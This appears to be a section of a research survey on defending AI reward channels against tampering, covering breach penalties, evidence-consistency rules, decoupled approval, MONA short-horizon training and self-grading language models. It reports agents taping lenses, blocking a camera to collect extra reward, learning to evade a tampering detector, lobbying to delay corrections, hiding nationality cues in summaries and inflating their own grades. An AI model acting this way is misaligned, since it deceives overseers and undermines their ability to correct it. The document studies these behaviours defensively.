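The path-specific part protects only what the designers mark as delicate. Suppose they mark the lens, and the robot puts a cardboard mock-up of a crate in the bay, for a reward of 10 and a penalty of 0.1. The mock-up earns a reward of 100 per unit of penalty, so the robot prefers it to careful pushing at every λ. Marking the bay's contents as delicate wouldn't solve this, because the honest robot also earns its reward by changing them. A belief-based reward could tell the two apart if the robot's beliefs distinguish cardboard from a real crate and the reward program reads those beliefs correctly.

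## Protecting the reward channel directly

Designers can also defend the reward channel itself, meaning the sensors, the reward program, the links between them and any people who give feedback. Unlike a side-effect penalty, these defences treat interference with the channel as a problem of its own. They differ in how much the designers must know in advance about how the agent might tamper. (The calculations for the crate robot in this section are original to this text.)

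### A safety zone around the machinery

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes an AI system that runs a car factory and earns reward for each car that a sensor counts. The computer that runs the agent and its reward program is in a separate building, surrounded by five metres of mostly empty space. Sensors on the computer monitor this space. If anything new enters it, people receive an alert and the agent incurs a *breach penalty*.

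The agent could instead dig up the cable from the car sensor and feed false counts into it. Encryption prevents this, but the agent could still attack either end of the cable. If a false count could be as high as the agent liked, no fixed penalty would be enough to deter it, so Holtman caps the reward that depends on the sensor:

reward for a step = min(C, expected number of cars built)

The cap C is twice the production rate the designers expect over the next few months. The breach penalty then has to be large enough to cancel the most the agent could ever collect under the cap.

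Suppose the crate robot normally earns a reward of 1 per step, and rewards are capped at 2 per step. With γ = 0.9, a picture of a thousand crates is worth at most 2 × 10 = 20 instead of 10,000. A penalty of 20 for entering a zone around the camera cancels any gain from taping the lens, while pushing the real crate is still worth 10.

Doing the task honestly doesn't trigger the breach penalty, so raising the penalty doesn't discourage the agent from doing it. But Holtman warns against making the penalty arbitrarily large. It applies no matter who enters the zone, so the agent has a reason to keep everyone out. With a huge penalty, a capable agent would put all its resources into guarding the computer against natural disasters and possible attackers, and might endanger people who never meant to attack it.

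The cap would also help a general side-effect penalty. Such a penalty can make the agent work honestly again only if faking earns less reward per unit of penalty than honest work does. With a cap at twice the honest reward, this is guaranteed if faking incurs more than twice the penalty for honest work. Without a cap, a picture of a thousand crates would have to incur more than a thousand times that penalty. But the cap doesn't help if covering the lens counts as a smaller change than moving a crate.

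The breach penalty works only if the agent correctly predicts that a breach will trigger it. Holtman imagines an agent that paints pink polka dots on a robot. The agent has never seen how the breach sensors respond to such a robot, and wrongly estimates a 0.027% chance per step that they will react. It therefore sends the robot in to tamper with the computer. Side-effect penalties that depend on the agent's predictions can fail in the same way.

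As an extra precaution, Holtman suggests placing a button inside the factory, surrounded by the same kind of sensors. The agent would earn a high reward for pressing the button without setting off the sensors, and pressing it would shut the agent down. If the agent learned to fool the sensors, it would therefore try to reach the button before the computer.

Holtman proposes a similar safety zone for the car sensor, but concedes that the agent might still stage fake scenes in front of it. The crate robot, for example, could put a cardboard crate in the bay without going near the camera. The cap would limit the reward for doing so, but the breach penalty wouldn't apply, and a general side-effect penalty might well be smaller for a cardboard crate than for a real one.

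Holtman proposes letting people correct the reward function through a separate terminal, though they must first notice the fake. To stop the agent from resisting, the reward includes a term that compensates it exactly for the expected effect of each correction. In a simulated factory, an agent without this term spent resources lobbying people to delay a correction whenever lobbying could work, while an agent with the term never lobbied.

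### Ruling out actions that distort the evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule that doesn't require designers to list ways of tampering. Their agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, which describes how good each state really is, and tries to maximize that function rather than the reward itself.

This isn't enough on its own, because the agent can fake the evidence. Suppose the crate robot is 80% sure that its designers want the crate in the bay and 20% sure that they want it outside. It acts once and receives a reward of 1 if the camera shows the crate where they want it, and 0 otherwise. Pushing the crate in has an expected score of 0.8. But the robot could leave the crate outside and cover the lens with a picture that guarantees a reward of 1. If it treated that reward as genuine evidence,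 it would conclude that the designers wanted the crate outside, so covering the lens would have an expected score of 1.

Everitt and Hutter therefore have the agent make two predictions about the reward in each state. B is its prediction of the reward it will actually see, including the effects of any tampering. C is the reward it would expect from its beliefs about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if

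B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every possible reward r and every state s that the action could lead to.

| Result of the action | Chance of a reward of 1, by B | Chance of a reward of 1, by C | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| crate in, lens clear | 0.8 | 0.8 | yes |
| crate out, lens clear | 0.2 | 0.2 | yes |
| crate out, lens covered | 1 | 0.2 | no |

Everitt and Hutter prove that, among the allowed actions, the agent gains nothing by influencing the reward signal. It chooses the action with the best expected result according to its current beliefs about the utility function, and can still learn from the reward it then receives.

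They also tested the rule on a toy problem with 20 states, made by combining five situations with four reward sensors. One sensor worked, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always showed −3, and one always showed +3. An ordinary agent always chose the sensor that showed +3. Under most settings, the rule allowed only states with the working sensor.

The rule has no penalty weight to tune, but it doesn't forbid all tampering. If the robot is certain that its designers want the crate in the bay, it may push the crate in and cover the lens, because it expects a reward of 1 whether or not it covers the lens. It has no reason to cover the lens, but Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that the agent could still tamper by accident. A side-effect penalty could discourage such accidents, as it could for an agent with a path-specific objective.

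The proof covers only one action followed by one reward, and it assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensor works properly. Everitt and Hutter suggest working out C from a few states that the designers know are free of tampering. Two well-chosen states were enough in the toy problem. These states give the agent outside knowledge that it needs to recognise a corrupted reward.

### Asking about one action and taking another

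Another approach is to get feedback on a different action from the one the agent takes. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train agents on approval, a supervisor's rating that already accounts for an action's long-term consequences. The agent therefore only has to choose the action with the highest rating at each step. In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor to rate the other.

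Suppose the supervisor would rate pushing the crate 1 and taping the lens 0, but taping adds 5 to whatever rating arrives on that step. If the robot asks about the action it has just taken, it receives 1 for pushing and 5 for taping, so training favours taping.

With decoupled approval, a robot that pushes half the time and tapes half the time receives the extra 5 on half of its questions about each action. The average rating is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 for pushing and 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 for taping. The difference is still 1, as in the supervisor's true ratings, so training favours pushing.

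Uesato and colleagues prove that this works on average if tampering adds the same amount to every rating, an assumption they consider too strong for many real settings. The method can fail if tampering raises only the rating of tampering itself. They also assume that the supervisor's ratings are accurate, but the supervisor doesn't need to recognise tampering.

They tested the method in REALab, a 3D environment that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built to study tampering. Most simulations deliver rewards through a channel that the agent can't touch. In REALab, the distance between two blocks represents the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks or carry them away. The task is to collect small apples worth 1 each and then a large apple worth 10, which is behind a door and ends the episode when collected.

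The table shows the results after training, averaged over two runs for most agents. An episode counts as tampering if the reading from the blocks is ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| the same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
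| approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| secure reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| the same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 2% | 14.4 |

The penalty for detected tampering came from a neural network trained to recognise tampering. Uesato and colleagues found that the network caught every case when they tested it on an ordinary agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against the network eventually learned to evade it. When the reward was secure, the same penalty reduced the share of episodes with disturbed blocks from 6% to 2% and lowered the agent's reward only slightly.

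The penalty, which applied to tampering rather than to side effects in general, therefore helped with accidents but couldn't overcome a strong incentive to tamper. Relative reachability might do even worse in this environment, because collecting an apple uses it up for good, while the agent can usually put a block back.

### Blocked cameras and short horizons

Even without decoupling, the agents trained on approval tampered much less than the ordinary agent, partly because they looked only one step ahead. *MONA* studies this effect in a small grid called Camera Dropbox, where an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 on every step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, but a camera ends it early when it detects a box going in, because the designers want only one box in the hole. The agent can get around this by pushing a box in front of the camera and then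 pushing both boxes into the hole.

Unlike the camera in the crate example, this one supervises the agent and doesn't compute the reward. Blocking it therefore gives the agent more time to collect reward that the designers didn't mean to offer.

A MONA agent optimises only the current step's reward and approval score. In Camera Dropbox, the approval score measures how well placed the agent would be after that step to do the task as intended. The score therefore accounts for steps far ahead, although the agent doesn't optimise the rewards from those steps.

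Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the data the MONA researchers released. After ordinary training, agents blocked the camera to collect extra reward in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

The short horizon works because blocking the camera immediately reduces reward by 0.01, while the extra reward arrives several steps later. Ordinary training credits the earlier move for that later reward, but MONA doesn't. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA training eliminated the behavior.

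They also tried horizons between one step and the whole episode. Longer horizons led to more camera-blocking, although the agent could safely look further ahead when it needed more boxes to block the camera. Outside a toy grid, designers won't know how many steps the shortest tampering plan takes.

A short horizon doesn't prevent tampering that raises reward on the same step. In REALab, agents trained on approval without decoupling mostly collected apples until they came close to a block, then picked it up because that immediately raised their feedback. If the crate robot is already holding a picture of five crates, it has the same reason to tape it up, unless the approval score for pushing is more than 4 higher than the score for taping.

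The designers also decide what counts as a step. If "deliver the crate" is a single step, it could include taping the lens on the way. *MONA* recommends making each step small enough for people to evaluate accurately.

A short horizon weakens a side-effect penalty that uses the inaction baseline. This baseline penalises permanent tape on every step, but an agent that looks only one step ahead counts just the first penalty. The stepwise baseline penalises the tape only once, so a short horizon doesn't weaken it.

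A penalty can also outweigh the approval score. Suppose the crate can't come back out but the tape peels off, so the undiscounted penalties are 0.5 for pushing and 0 for taping. Both actions earn an immediate reward of 1. If the approval score is 1 higher for pushing than for taping, the robot pushes the crate when the penalty weight λ is below 2 and tapes the lens when λ is above 2.

### Where the approval comes from

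The approval score in Camera Dropbox came from a perfect solution to the task, which designers wouldn't normally have. They could instead score each action by its observed outcome, but this can bring back the incentive to tamper.

*MONA* demonstrates this with a language model that processes loan applications. The model first summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. In the training data, the supposedly correct decision always depends on nationality, and matches the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. When two applicants had identical finances, it expressed more doubts about the one it was supposed to reject.

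The MONA method prevented hints about nationality when the approval depended only on the summary. The researchers then had a separate, fixed model make a decision from each summary and used the result as the approval score. The hints returned because they led to better-scoring decisions.

Heath tried to learn the approval score from examples of agents' behaviour in Camera Dropbox. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it was part of camera-blocking. The approval score was the difference between the two probabilities.

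In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. The agent may have been too poorly trained to tamper, much as an agent with a very high side-effect penalty avoids tampering by doing nothing. With more training, it might have learned to do the task or to block the camera.

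### Language models that grade themselves

A language model that grades its own work can tamper in a single step. Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. They compared three arrangements:

- The model answered, and an outside measure of accuracy set the reward.
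- The model also graded its answer, but the outside measure still set the reward.
- The model's own grade was its reward.

Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. When the model's grade for its own work set its reward, inflation reached about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. When the grade didn't affect the reward, inflation was still about 0.55 for summaries but near zero or negative for film reviews and arithmetic.

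The accuracy of a summary was its ROUGE score, which measures the summary's word overlap with a reference summary. A good summary can still score low, so an inflation of 0.55 doesn't necessarily mean that the model badly overrated its work. The rise from 0.55 to 0.92 is more informative, because the two arrangements differed only in whether the grade set the reward.

Inflating the grade didn't always replace doing the task. Mistral-7B reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while still giving itself inflated grades.

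A short horizon wouldn't help here, because each round has its own reward and the model can inflate its grade within that round. A general side-effect penalty probably wouldn't help either, because writing "1" instead of "0.2" changes almost nothing else in the world, while writing better summaries might change a lot. Separating the grade from the reward removed the direct incentive to inflate the grade. However, Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether people deploy them.

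### The missing experiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to give an agent both a general side-effect penalty and a way to tamper with its reward. Of the closest experiments, Metoyer's penalised only the tampering action. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reported that a similar reset action reduced successful runs from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20, but didn't test whether a side-effect penalty would help.

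*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a different defence on simulated robots with faulty sensors. One robot receives a false bonus when it runs with its front end close to the ground, which imitates a sensor that overestimates speed. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) varies a penalty weight from 0 to 20 for language models that search sets of rules for loopholes. The penalties are for bad outcomes listed in a scoring guide, not for side effects in general. The models kept looking for loopholes that satisfied the changed rules.

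Camera Dropbox would suit the missing experiment because its code is public and the agent can already tamper. The following estimate of the likely result for relative reachability is this report's own, and it assumes undiscounted reachability and the stepwise baseline. Nothing in the grid moves by itself, so a plan's total penalty is the share of states that the agent could reach at the start but not at the end.

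The grid has 16 squares. Once a box is in the hole it can't come back out, which rules out about 15/16 of the arrangements that the agent could have reached, so delivering one box without blocking the camera incurs nearly the largest possible penalty. Blocking the camera and delivering both boxes adds at most about 7% to the penalty but nearly doubles the reward. Because tampering earns more reward per unit of penalty, no λ would make the agent deliver just one box, and a high enough λ would only make it do nothing.

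The inaction baseline might give a better result, because the penalty would apply again on every step until the episode ended. An honest delivery ends the episode immediately, but an agent that blocks the camera would keep incurring the penalty for the first box while it delivered the second.
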